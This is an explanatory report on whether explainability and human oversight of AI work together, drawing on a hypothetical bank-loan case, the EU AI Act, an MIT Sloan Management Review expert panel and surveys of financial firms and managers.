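# Explainability and human oversight of AI: what surveys of managers and experiments with reviewers show

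## What are explainability and human oversight, and how could one depend on the other?

Explainability and human oversight are two safeguards that organisations use when the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) affect people. Explainability is the ability to give people a clear and meaningful account of why an AI system produced an output. Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system with the power to question, correct, override or stop it. Most members of an expert panel that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group ran in 2025 said that firms need both. Oversight could depend on explainability because a person who cannot tell why a system recommended something seems badly placed to judge whether the recommendation is right.

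Researchers have to measure whether explanations help people catch errors, rather than rely on opinion. Surveys of managers do not settle the question, because they mostly collect self-reports, which are respondents' descriptions of their own or their firm's conduct that nobody has observed.

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed electrician asks a bank for €20,000 to buy a van. The bank's AI system, which estimates how likely applicants are to repay, recommends refusal. A loan officer must accept or overrule the recommendation before it takes effect. The recommendation is wrong because the system's data still list a loan that the electrician paid off in the spring.

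The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system. The officer is a reviewer, the person who checks a particular AI output before or after it takes effect. Interpretability is narrower and more technical than explainability, and concerns how a model's inputs and inner workings produce its outputs. An engineer who traces how a debt figure passes through the credit model is working on interpretability. That trace may not help the officer, who needs a reason she can use in her review.

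*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar across psychology, computer science, philosophy and law, defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. Oversight is effective, in this framework, if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The framework also separates layers of oversight. An officer who overrules one recommendation works in real time. Developers provide systemic oversight when they watch thousands of recommendations for drift and retrain the model if they find it, and a compliance officer enforces law and contract. An explanation of a single output matters most directly to the officer reviewing that output, though developers can use it too.

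### What the bank could show the officer

If the officer's screen shows only "refuse", she has a black-box recommendation, meaning an AI recommendation given without a reason. The bank could add several things to it.

Feature attribution is a type of explanation that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP, a common method, uses a formula from game theory. It measures how the prediction changes when an input becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the inputs could become known. In an invented example, the average applicant has an estimated 70% chance of repaying a loan. Knowing only this applicant's debts lowers the estimate to 40%, knowing only the irregular income lowers it to 60%, and knowing both lowers it to 35%. Debt lowers the estimate by 30 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its score is −27.5. Income scores −7.5,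 and the two scores add up to the full drop of 35 points. The officer can see from the scores that debt drove the refusal, but not that the debt figure is out of date, because SHAP scores an input's influence whether or not the input is correct.

A narrative explanation is a written rationale for an AI output, usually produced by a language model. For the refused loan, one might be "Existing debts are high relative to an irregular income." This is easier to understand than a row of scores. But a language model can write a sensible reason that doesn't match the calculation behind the refusal, and the officer cannot tell from the text whether it matches.

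The bank could instead show the officer the evidence itself, such as the credit-register entry for the old loan with its date and balance. This would not explain much about how the model weighed the entry, but she could check the entry against the electrician's bank statements, which for this particular error is more useful than the scores.

A confidence score, such as "82% certain", explains the least of these. It gives no reason, so it hardly counts as an explanation under the definition above. It can help the officer choose which files to check more closely, but only if the system is right more often when it reports higher certainty. A system may well be confident even when it is working from a wrong debt figure.

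### From an explanation to a corrected error

This helps the electrician only if the officer reads the explanation, compares it with something she knows, notices the flaw, and has the authority and time to act. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar sequence for oversight in general. In their account, an overseer can monitor a system only if the relevant information is available and she detects it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, and the action must be feasible.

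An officer can fail to read the attribution simply because it sits behind a tab or because there are forty files to clear before lunch. Gaube and colleagues list poorly designed interfaces, too little time and information scattered over several systems among the causes. They add that people are bad at staying alert through long stretches of passive monitoring.

The officer can catch an error by comparison only if she has information independent of the model's. If her file draws on the same credit register as the model, the paid-off loan is recorded wrongly in both, and the explanation matches what she believes. If she also has the electrician's bank statements, she can find the contradiction. This step depends far more on the reviewer's knowledge than on the quality of the explanation, because a better explanation cannot supply a fact that neither she nor the model has.

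A loan officer may miss the AI's error even with the applicant's statements in front of her. If the AI gives high debt as its reason for refusing a loan, the reason is plausible and she has little cause to check it against the statements. Following the AI when it is wrong is over-reliance. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is overriding the AI when it is right. For example, an officer who sees that irregular income counted against an applicant may think this unfair to the self-employed and approve a loan that the applicant will not repay.

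Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify stepping in. On this view, an explanation might make the officer better at telling bad recommendations from good ones, or it might only move her threshold, so that she overrules more or fewer recommendations, good and bad alike. If it only makes her more suspicious, she will catch more errors but also overrule more correct recommendations.

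An overseer who doubts an AI output must then act on that doubt. If the bank demands a written justification for every override but none for an acceptance, and measures officers by files closed per day, an officer with doubts will often let the refusal stand. Such rules invite rubber-stamping, which means approving AI outputs without real scrutiny. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance among the sources of the problem, along with split responsibility. When they applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person carries the responsibility but lacks the power to prevent the harm.

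Every step has to succeed, so the success rates multiply. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the officer reads the explanation in 80% of the cases where the AI is wrong. She has relevant independent knowledge in 60% of those, notices the flaw in 70% of those, and can act in 90% of those. The explanation then leads to a correction in about 30% of the cases where the AI is wrong (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9). If she has independent knowledge in only 20% of the files she reads, the figure falls to about 10%, however good the explanation is.

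Gaube and colleagues say only that transparency, including explainability, "may be" a prerequisite for effective oversight. Elsewhere they list the limited effectiveness of explainability among the factors that hinder oversight.

### What "complementary" would mean

People who call explainability and oversight complementary seldom say what would show them wrong. A definition in terms of errors makes the claim testable. Let x be 1 if the bank provides explanations and 0 if it does not. Let r be 1 if a person reviews the recommendations and 0 if nobody does. Let c(x,r) be the share of the AI's errors that the bank stops, counting all the errors the system would have made with neither control in place. Complementary controls are two safeguards of which each is worth more when the other is present. In symbols, the two are complements if

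c(1,1) − c(0,1) > c(1,0) − c(0,0)

The left side is what explanations add when somebody reviews the recommendations, and the right side is what they add when nobody does. If the left side is smaller, the controls are substitutes, meaning each adds less when the other is present. If the sides are equal, the controls are independent. Rearranging the terms gives the same test for what the reviewer adds, so the result is the same whichever control one starts from.

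Here are some invented numbers.

| | Nobody reviews | The officer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0% | 40% |
| Explanations | 5% | 55% |

The 5% is there because explanations can be useful without a reviewer. Developers who see that closed loans are driving refusals can fix the model. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, that is itself a form of oversight, so r has to mean only the review of individual recommendations. Explanations add 15 points with the officer in place and 5 without her, so the two controls are complements, with a surplus of 10 points.

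If the 55% were 35% instead, explanations would add 5 points when nobody reviews and take away 5 when the officer does, so the controls would be substitutes under the definition. They would also interfere with each other, since the bank would stop fewer errors with both controls than with the officer alone. This could happen if the officer read a fluent paragraph about debt instead of going through the bank statements as before.

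Two controls can be substitutes without interfering with each other, though. Suppose the developers remove 5% of the errors and the officer then catches 40% of the rest, the same share she would have caught anyway. Together they stop 43% of the errors. Explanations add 3 points instead of 5 because the officer would have caught some of the errors the developers fixed. The two controls would count as independent at 45%, so at 43% they count as mild substitutes, although having both is still better than having either one. To be complements, explanations would have to make the officer better at her job.

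It is also a weaker claim than saying that firms need both. In the table, the officer stops 40% of the errors without an explanation. Someone who thinks oversight is impossible without explainability must also believe that c(0,1) is close to zero, which is a separate empirical claim.

Experiments with reviewers are usually simpler than the formula suggests. If the experimenters keep the AI model fixed, nobody repairs it, so both terms on the right are zero. They then only need to test whether reviewers with explanations stop more errors than reviewers without them.

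The measure leaves out sound recommendations that the officer wrongly overrules, and this omission can reverse a verdict on whether explanations help. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. On the numbers in the table, giving the officer explanations raises the errors stopped from 40 to 55. If the explanations also lead her to overrule 20 more of the 900 sound recommendations, the bank ends up with five more wrong decisions than before. The count therefore has to include both over-reliance and under-reliance. Ideally, it would also include the size of each mistake, since a wrongly refused van loan and a large loan that nobody repays are each one error in c(x,r).

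### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties of both explainability and human oversight, which serve different people. Its strictest rules cover systems classed as high-risk, such as credit scoring, an example given by Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not affect a system's classification, and that oversight is a condition of compliance. Under that reading, a bank could not take its credit scoring system out of the high-risk class by having an officer oversee it.

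The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers (the firms that supply AI systems) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on its output automatically), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These abilities are close to the chain above, from reading to acting. Explanations come up only under interpretation, where Article 14 gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account. Article 14 itself does not require a reason for each recommendation. The step of authority falls to deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European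 Commission's *Article 26* page in a version from before the 2026 amendment.

A bank could satisfy much of this on paper. Langer and colleagues describe an auditor who checks that the overseer has heard about automation bias and that a stop button exists, and they point out that such a checklist may show compliance without showing that oversight works. They suggest instead watching overseers for a set period and recording whether they detect bad outputs, intervene and override accurately, which would measure both c(x,1) and mistaken overrides. They concede that this is expensive, that results may not carry over from one setting to another, and that nobody has settled how often a firm would need to repeat the test.

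None of these oversight duties binds yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as access to essential services, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps its present credit model unchanged could therefore remain exempt for some time after 2027.

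Article 86 can give the electrician a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if such a decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says the purpose is to let people challenge the decision. In the van case, this might work better than the officer's review, since only the electrician is certain to know that the old loan is paid off. But the explanation comes after the refusal, and it helps only applicants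 who ask for it and then complain.

It is unclear whether the electrician could use this right today. Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendment by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the provisions that were not postponed began to apply. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

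## Why do most experts on the MIT Sloan Management Review panel say both are needed?

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review, the magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked 30 invited experts whether they agreed that "effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." Of the 30, 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. They gave several reasons in their comments, but only some of these support the claim that oversight and explainability are complementary.

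The resulting article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, had appeared by June 2025. It is part of a series, then in its fourth year, on responsible AI, the usual business term for managing AI's risks to people. Data Privacy Brasil, the research organisation of panellist Bruno Bioni, reprinted the article in full. The panel includes academics and practitioners from firms such as Nasdaq and Intel, and the article quotes 20 of the 30 panellists. The organisers also surveyed executives that spring and received 1,221 responses, but they report no survey answers to this question. The 77% is therefore expert opinion about AI systems in general and does not describe what any firm does.

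### Why most panellists reject the statement

Linda Leopold of the clothing retailer H&M argues that effective oversight "actually relies on" explainability. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Canada says that someone who does not understand how an AI system makes decisions will struggle to guide or adjust it. Belona Sonna of the Australian National University says overseers can find and address bias more easily if they have some insight into how the model operates. Stanford's Riyanka Roy Choudhury argues that understanding the AI's reasoning allows a person to make an informed choice between trusting a decision and overriding it.

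How far this holds depends on what the reviewer is checking. A lawyer reviewing an AI summary of a contract can compare it with the contract, so she doesn't need to know how the system wrote it. A loan officer cannot yet check whether the electrician will repay. She has to judge the recommendation by what went into it, so an explanation helps her much more. Even so, the bank statements alone could show her this particular error. The panel's statement covers all AI systems, so a panellist thinking of credit decisions could reasonably vote differently from one thinking of contract summaries.

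Richard Benjamins of RAIght.ai argues that because AI systems make mistakes, a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without understanding the reason for it is not acting professionally. But understanding the reason reduces wrong diagnoses only if it leads the doctor to reject some of them, and a second test might do that better. Some philosophers go further and hold that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanations, because the outcome is what matters. Part of Benjamins's argument still holds, since a doctor may have a professional duty to understand a diagnosis even when that doesn't change the result.

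Douglas Hamilton of Nasdaq says people want "satisfying explanations" that match their gut feeling or their expertise, and that these differ from the strictly computational explanations AI systems often give. The organisers present this observation in support of explainability, but it is also a reason for caution, because a bank that writes its explanations to satisfy the officer could make her more confident in a wrong refusal.

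Several panellists think human oversight works poorly without explanations. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank expects it to become superficial, with the person reduced to a rubber stamp. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore thinks that opacity encourages rubber-stamping over time by people who are only notionally "in the loop", the usual phrase for taking part in an automated decision. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW warns of misplaced trust. Another panellist, Chow, sees "a dangerous illusion of control" and suggests that more human oversight may increase the need for explainability. Chow's suggestion is the closest in the article to the definition of complementary controls, because it implies that explanations are more useful when somebody reviews the outputs.

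These predictions are plausible, but the panellists quoted offer no measurements to support them, and a missing explanation is only one cause of rubber-stamping. An officer with forty files to clear before lunch may approve them all even with the reasons on her screen. An explanation gives her neither time nor authority, and a fluent one could make rubber-stamping more comfortable, since she can tell herself that she read the reason. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, says that simply including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, frequently because organisations implement oversight badly or the person lacks control over the system (EDPS, 2025). TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* reports that executives at the 2026 MIT Sloan CIO Symposium, a conference for heads of IT, also called the human in the loop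 a false sense of security.

Other panellists argue that the two controls do different jobs. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity says their purposes differ so much that nobody should treat them as trade-offs or substitutes. Hoffmann says explanations also help people other than the reviewer, such as developers who debug a system, regulators who check compliance, and business leaders who manage risk. These uses are a good reason to keep explanations in a firm that already has strong reviewers, but they do little to show that the controls are complementary. If explanations help developers just as much whether or not an officer reviews the files, the two controls are independent under the definition above.

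The purposes of explainability and human oversight also overlap more than Carrier acknowledges. Ben Dias of IAG says that explainability helps users and operators spot outliers and errors, which is also much of a reviewer's job. Where the two controls catch the same errors, they will tend to be substitutes.

Some panelists defend explanations on grounds of due process. Renato Leite Monteiro of e& says that explanations let people understand and challenge automated decisions that affect them, which reflects values such as autonomy and fairness. Bioni says people lose "informational due process" when a system lacks explainability by design. Carrier calls it "the right thing to do" to describe a system's basic logic and possible consequences in plain language. On this view, the electrician should get a reason for the refusal even if the reason never helped a loan officer catch an error, so no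 experiment with reviewers could refute the argument. It is probably the panel's most secure argument against the statement, but it doesn't show whether explanations make oversight work better.

Several panellists also appeal to trust, which is a weaker argument because trust is useful only when the system is trustworthy. Dias says systems must be explainable to establish trust with their users, and Idoia Salazar of OdiseIA says trust cannot rest on human monitoring alone, particularly in health care, finance and criminal justice.

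### Where panellists doubt explainability

Seven of the 30 panellists agreed with the statement or took neither side. The organisers do not say how each person they quote voted, and some of the doubts come from panellists who also argue for the majority's view.

David R. Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank thinks the need for explainability depends on context, and wants people to specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose. In the van case, the officer needs the debt figure and its date, the electrician needs to know which entry to dispute, and the developers need to know whether closed loans are driving refusals across thousands of files. A single explanation tool may serve one of them well and the others badly. Hardoon's point doesn't favor either side of the panel's vote, but it shows that the phrase "the need for explainability" is vague.

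Teemu Roos, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, accepts that explainability can take many forms, one of which is a clear description of how a system behaves. He thinks many modern systems are too complex for that kind and that people should give it up. Chesterman, who calls oversight and explainability mutually reinforcing, also concedes that explainability involves trade-offs with complexity and performance. For example, a bank might have to choose between a simple credit model that it can explain and a complicated one that makes fewer mistakes.

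Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management calls AI explainability "a fallacy", arguing that AI reasoning systems now rival the human brain in sophistication and complexity. But nobody can trace a loan officer's decision through her neurons either, and a bank still asks her for reasons, which a colleague can check against the file. Complexity makes a system much harder to interpret, but it is less of an obstacle to getting reasons that somebody can check. Walsh could reply that people also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions, and that a language model can do the same at scale.

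Walsh's remark also shows why a vote is hard to interpret. Someone who thinks explainability is impossible might agree with the statement, because people must then rely on oversight alone, or disagree with it, because oversight cannot reduce the need for something that nobody can have.

Škopac, whom the organisers also quote for the majority's side, raises the most important doubt. She says that explainability sometimes "just isn't possible", and that strong oversight and domain expertise are then critical for keeping things on track. Her two positions are consistent, since a firm can need an explanation and be unable to get one. But if skilled people can keep a system on track without explanations, oversight without explainability need not be superficial, contrary to what Gupta and Salazar think. In the notation of the bank example, Škopac must believe that c(0,1), the share of errors that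 reviewers stop without explanations, can be well above zero, while Gupta and Salazar seem to put it close to zero. This share could be measured, but the headline figure of 77% doesn't show that the panel disagrees about it.

### What the organisers recommend

The organisers close with four recommendations, drawn from their own experience and the panel's comments. The first is to design AI systems so that people can oversee them. Systems should produce evidence for or against their results, keep detailed logs of activity and changes, flag some decisions for escalation, and show outputs with context or confidence scores. Few of these are strictly explanations. The evidence for or against a result comes nearest, and it resembles the credit-register entry that would have helped the loan officer more than attribution scores.

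The same recommendation is that firms compare the rate at which reviewers reject outputs in practice with the rate in testing. If a credit system was wrong in 10% of its test cases and is still wrong that often, officers who now reject 1% of its recommendations stop at most a tenth of the errors, even if every rejection is correct. A low rejection rate can also result from a better model or easier applications, so the bank would need to check a sample of accepted recommendations before blaming anyone. The comparison is still the most useful item on the list because it tracks what reviewers do.

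Second, the organisers want firms to train users in AI generally and in the particular system, including its limits, biases and typical failures. They say that expertise in the subject or the process is not enough. This is compatible with Škopac's emphasis on domain expertise, since both may be necessary. For example, an officer who knows lending but not the model may not suspect that it counts closed loans, and even if she does suspect it, she may be unable to confirm it without other information about the applicant.

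The third recommendation is to match the review of explanations to the use. The organisers say effective oversight of a counterintuitive medical diagnosis must always involve reviewing the system's explanation, while oversight of inventory management or pricing might do so less often. This saves time, but a rule that requires review only when a decision is surprising would miss the electrician's case, because refusing a heavily indebted applicant looks reasonable and the error is in the data on the debt. A bank could instead base the rule on stakes and have an officer read the reason for every refusal above a certain amount. The organisers also warn against "explainability theater", which they do not define but which presumably means explanations that a firm displays for show and that change no decision. They ask how a firm can avoid it but do not answer.

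Their last recommendation is to avoid the illusion of control. A firm that overemphasizes explanations when practical limits prevent good ones can give itself a false sense of control, and superficial oversight can make a firm look accountable when it isn't. They advise firms to check how both controls work in their own setting and adjust. In *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough*, BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, gives similar advice on generative AI, telling firms to design oversight instead of merely delegating it. The advice is sensible, but it gives the doubters considerable support, because if each firm has to find out whether its explanations lead to real understanding, the panel's majority cannot have settled the matter in general.

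### How much 23 votes can show

The 77% who rejected the statement were 23 of the panel's 30 experts, so one person changing their answer would have moved the figure to 73% or 80%. If the organisers had drawn the 30 at random from a larger population of AI experts, we could estimate with 95% confidence that between roughly 59% and 88% of that population would reject the statement, which is a majority even at the low end.

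The organisers invited the panellists, and a margin of error for random samples does not account for the effect of choosing whom to ask. They also invite some of the same people again. Leopold, Hardoon (then at UnionBank of the Philippines) and Benjamins (then at Telefónica) all appear in *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article on an earlier panel in the series. People who work on responsible AI may know more than most about how firms use explanations, but they also have professional reasons to favour more safeguards, and BCG sells advice on the subject. They may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different interests.

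The wording causes a larger problem. The statement is about *effective* oversight, and panellists disagree about what makes oversight effective. Those who think a reviewer cannot be effective without explanations have to reject the statement, because effective oversight then already includes explanations and cannot reduce the need for them. Leopold argues this way, so her answer follows from what she means by "effective", regardless of how reviewers perform in practice.

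The statement seems much more plausible if "effective" just means that reviewers stop nearly all the errors. In the invented figures for the bank, explanations stopped 5% of errors when nobody reviewed the recommendations. If an officer stopped 97% without explanations, adding them could stop at most another 3%. Explanations would then add less with her than without her, so the two controls would be substitutes. On that reading, a panellist who cared only about catching errors should agree with the statement, though one who cared about the electrician's right to a reason could still reject it.

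The panel had no agreed definition of effective human oversight to work from. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that many researchers discuss effective oversight, but that too little attention has gone to when oversight is effective. In the article on the earlier panel about AI failures, the organisers acknowledged that many answers depended on what people meant by a "mature" programme and a "failure". The 2025 article does not discuss the meaning of "effective" in this way.

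The organisers also conclude more than the vote shows when they call the two controls "complementary". If "need" means the errors that explanations would help to stop, the statement is true only if the controls are substitutes, so a panellist who rejects it is committed only to denying that they are. The controls could then be complements, but they could also be independent, as Carrier's argument implies. Many of the panellists do call the controls complementary in their comments, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins of Intel Labs says that they "work in tandem". But the vote would have been the same if all 23 had thought the controls independent. The organisers describe the vote accurately when they say that the presence of one "does not diminish the need for the other".

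According to the article's subtitle, the experts debate another question, whether oversight can *replace* the need for explainability. Someone could think that good reviewers cut the need for explanations by half and still deny that they replace it. The 77% rejected the weaker claim that oversight reduces the need, so they presumably reject the stronger one too, but a reader who sees only the subtitle will not learn how strong the panel's view was.

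### How the result compares with other panels in the series

Large majorities are common in this series. In the earlier panel on failures, 17 of 20 members (85%) agreed that mature responsible AI programmes minimise AI system failures. In *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable*, the first panel article of 2025, 73% agreed that companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek can be held accountable for how they develop their products. If that panel also had 30 members, its majority and the one on explainability differ by one person. In the first panel of 2026, nearly 80% agreed that responsible AI practices should address effects on the workforce, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact*.

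The panellists don't always agree, though. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Executives Are Coming to See RAI as More Than Just a Technology*, 40% agreed that executives usually think of responsible AI as a technology issue, 15% disagreed and 45% took neither side. The panellists were judging what executives believe, a fact they could only estimate. The statements that drew large majorities concern what responsible AI can achieve or what firms ought to do, and each time most of the panel favoured more responsibility. The vote on explainability fits this pattern, since anyone inclined to want more safeguards will resist a statement that lets firms reduce one.

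The organisers sometimes put survey data beside the panel's views. In the article on failures, they reported that 70% of respondents to their global survey had experienced at least one AI system failure. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Top Management Should Focus on Responsible AI* also included answers from 1,202 survey respondents. In the explainability article, however, the organisers give only the size of the 2025 survey.

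In 2026, a significant majority of a later panel in the series agreed that responsible AI efforts fail unless organisations cultivate human expertise capable of verifying AI systems, according to Career Ahead, a careers website. This supports what Škopac said about domain expertise a year earlier, and it fits the bank example, where the explanation was of little use to an officer with no independent information. The two votes are compatible, since a reviewer may need both expertise and explanations. But the 2026 statement has the same weakness as the one about effective oversight, because expertise "capable of verifying" AI is by definition the kind that works. The vote also doesn't show whether an expert reviewer verifies better with an explanation or with the bank statements alone.

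## What do managers and firms report about their explainability tools and human review?

The panel's experts gave opinions about AI in general. In several larger surveys, firms and managers described their own systems, although nearly all the answers are self-reports. The surveys show that explainability tools are common among financial firms. They show much less about human review, because most cover whether a firm has a review process, and hardly any cover how much output people check.

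### How many firms use explainability methods?

The highest reported use of explainability methods comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), its third survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, a financial regulator. Of the 118 firms that responded, 50 were UK banks. About 89 firms (75%) already used AI, and 81% of those (about 72) said they used some explainability method, which is 61% of all respondents.

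Feature importance was the most popular method, at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. These are presumably shares of the firms using AI, though the Bank doesn't restate the base. Feature importance here means a general ranking of a model's inputs. It could show a lender that debts usually matter more than income, but it would not show the loan officer why the system refused the electrician, as SHAP scores could. A lender with only the ranking would still be counted in the 81%.

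The 81% is also a share of firms, and a firm can have many AI systems. The median firm reported nine AI use cases, and the median among the largest UK banks was 39. A bank that applies SHAP to its credit model and nothing to the other 38 would presumably still answer yes. The figure also doesn't show who sees the explanations. A bank's developers might run SHAP before launch and never pass the results to a reviewer. In the notation of the bank example, that bank would report x = 1 while its officers work with x = 0.

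The mix of systems has also changed since 2024, when 32% of reported use cases were gradient boosting models and only 17% were foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Gradient boosting models add up the outputs of many small decision trees and usually work from a fixed list of inputs, so scoring each input is a natural way to explain them.

The Bank of England published the follow-up, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) reports that participation was voluntary and open until 31 July. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI. Most of the detailed findings rest on the 105 respondents who completed the full questionnaire. The 86% can't simply be compared with the 75% of 2024, according to the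 briefing, because the respondents and the questions both changed.

Generative AI now makes up 56% of the reported systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Neither summary includes a new figure for the use of explainability methods, and the 81% from 2024 is a poor guide to 2026. Input scores do little to explain why a language model wrote a particular paragraph, so a firm that uses SHAP on its credit model may have nothing comparable for its newer systems.

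*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 170 (50%) of the 340 financial firms that answered its question on explainability said they use explainability methods. Another 93 said they do not, and 77 were unsure or said the question did not apply. The centre, part of the University of Cambridge's business school, ran the survey online between October 2025 and January 2026. Respondents included 352 financial firms, 203 of them fintechs (financial technology companies), as well as AI vendors and regulators.

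Much of the gap between 81% and 50% arises because the two surveys count different groups of firms. The Bank of England's figure covers only firms that use AI, while the Cambridge question seems to have gone to all firms. About 81% of the Cambridge firms were adopting AI at some level (by coincidence the same number). If only those firms use explainability methods, then roughly 62% of the Cambridge adopters use them. The gap is therefore 31 points as published, 19 points among firms that use AI, and 11 points among all respondents.

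The samples could explain some of the remaining difference. In the Cambridge survey, 37% of the firms have 50 employees or fewer, and 58% are based in emerging or developing economies. The 77 unsure or inapplicable answers could also contribute, since some of those firms may have a method that the respondent did not know about.

A guest essay in the same report gives a different figure. Its author, from CGAP, an organisation that works on financial inclusion, writes that only 23% of industry respondents are "actively addressing" the lack of explainability. In the centre's own chart, 23% is the share of firms that were unsure or said the question did not apply. The essay's figure may come from another question or from the wrong bar of the chart, so the 50% is safer to quote.

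The centre contrasts the 50% with the 79% of regulators (of 125 who answered) who rate explainability as important or critical to their objectives, and concludes that there is a gap between expectations and practice. There probably is a gap, but the two numbers exaggerate it, because four of the five most common uses of AI in the survey are back-office tasks such as process automation, which a regulator may not want explained. A better comparison would include only firms that use AI for decisions about customers, such as credit decisions, and count how many can explain those decisions.

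### How well do firms and managers understand their AI?

The Bank of England also asked firms in 2024 how well they understood the AI technologies in their operations. Of the firms using AI or planning to use it within three years, 46% reported "partial understanding" and 34% "complete understanding". This group of about 100 firms, some of which had no AI running yet, is broader than the one used for the figures on explainability methods.

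About 34 firms claimed complete understanding of their AI, and about 72 had an explainability method. Even if all 34 were among the 72, about 38 firms with a method, just over half, did not claim complete understanding. The methods may still help firms understand their systems better than they otherwise would, but having one is weak evidence that a firm understands its AI.

The Bank attributes the partial understanding largely to models that firms buy from others. These made up a third of use cases in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Among systems that firms rated highly material, meaning important to their business or customers, the 2026 share was 53%. Legal 500 reports that for highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurance and on contracts. If the electrician's bank had bought its credit system, it might be able to show the loan officer only what the vendor chose to provide.

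The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked vendors to rate their financial clients' expertise in using explainability tools. Of the 131 who answered, 11% said their clients had no expertise, 41% said low, 41% moderate and 7% high. This outside view is useful because firms may be reluctant to call themselves incompetent. It has its own bias, though, because vendors who sell help with explanations gain if their clients seem to need it. Each vendor also gave a single rating for what may be dozens of very different customers.

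The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about software that automates or supports their tasks, such as allocating shifts, tracking workers' location or setting targets. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises their answers, and Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) give a longer account in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*.

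Among managers who use these tools, 27% reported that they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% reported unclear accountability when a decision is wrong. Nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The managers said whether they agreed with statements about safe and ethical use, and each percentage is the share who had observed that problem in their workplace.

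That wording probably makes 27% a low estimate of how many managers would struggle to explain a decision, because a manager who has never tried to follow the logic might truthfully report no difficulty.

The OECD also stresses that the tools behind the 27% figure range in sophistication and that not all of them use AI, so a simple scheduling program counts. If simple tools are easier to follow, the share among users of AI tools could be higher. The OECD describes its data as representative, which is an advantage over the UK and Cambridge surveys, whose results depend on which firms chose to reply.

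In the same survey, 60% of managers said the tools improve the quality of their decisions. They credited more information, faster decisions and more autonomy. A manager can believe this without being able to follow the software's logic, because an opaque recommendation may still be useful. But faster decisions don't always mean better review. A manager may decide faster because the relevant facts are on one screen, or because she has stopped looking for facts elsewhere.

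### What do firms say about human review?

In 2024 the Bank of England asked firms how far their AI systems make decisions on their own, which is an indirect measure of human review. Firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI use cases. The Bank says that 24% of those were semi-autonomous, meaning that the systems make a range of decisions themselves but are designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of use cases were fully autonomous.

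It is unclear what the 24% is a share of. Read literally, it is 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all use cases. But the Bank gives the neighbouring 2% as a share of all applications, so the 24% may be one too. The chart's caption instead calls the figures percentages of firms. If the caption is a mistake, between about 13% and 24% of use cases followed this design.

A larger problem is that referring critical or ambiguous cases to people works only if those cases are identified correctly. A semi-autonomous system would probably have classed the electrician's application as neither, because the sum was modest and the recorded debts pointed clearly towards refusal. It could then have refused the loan without any officer seeing the file.

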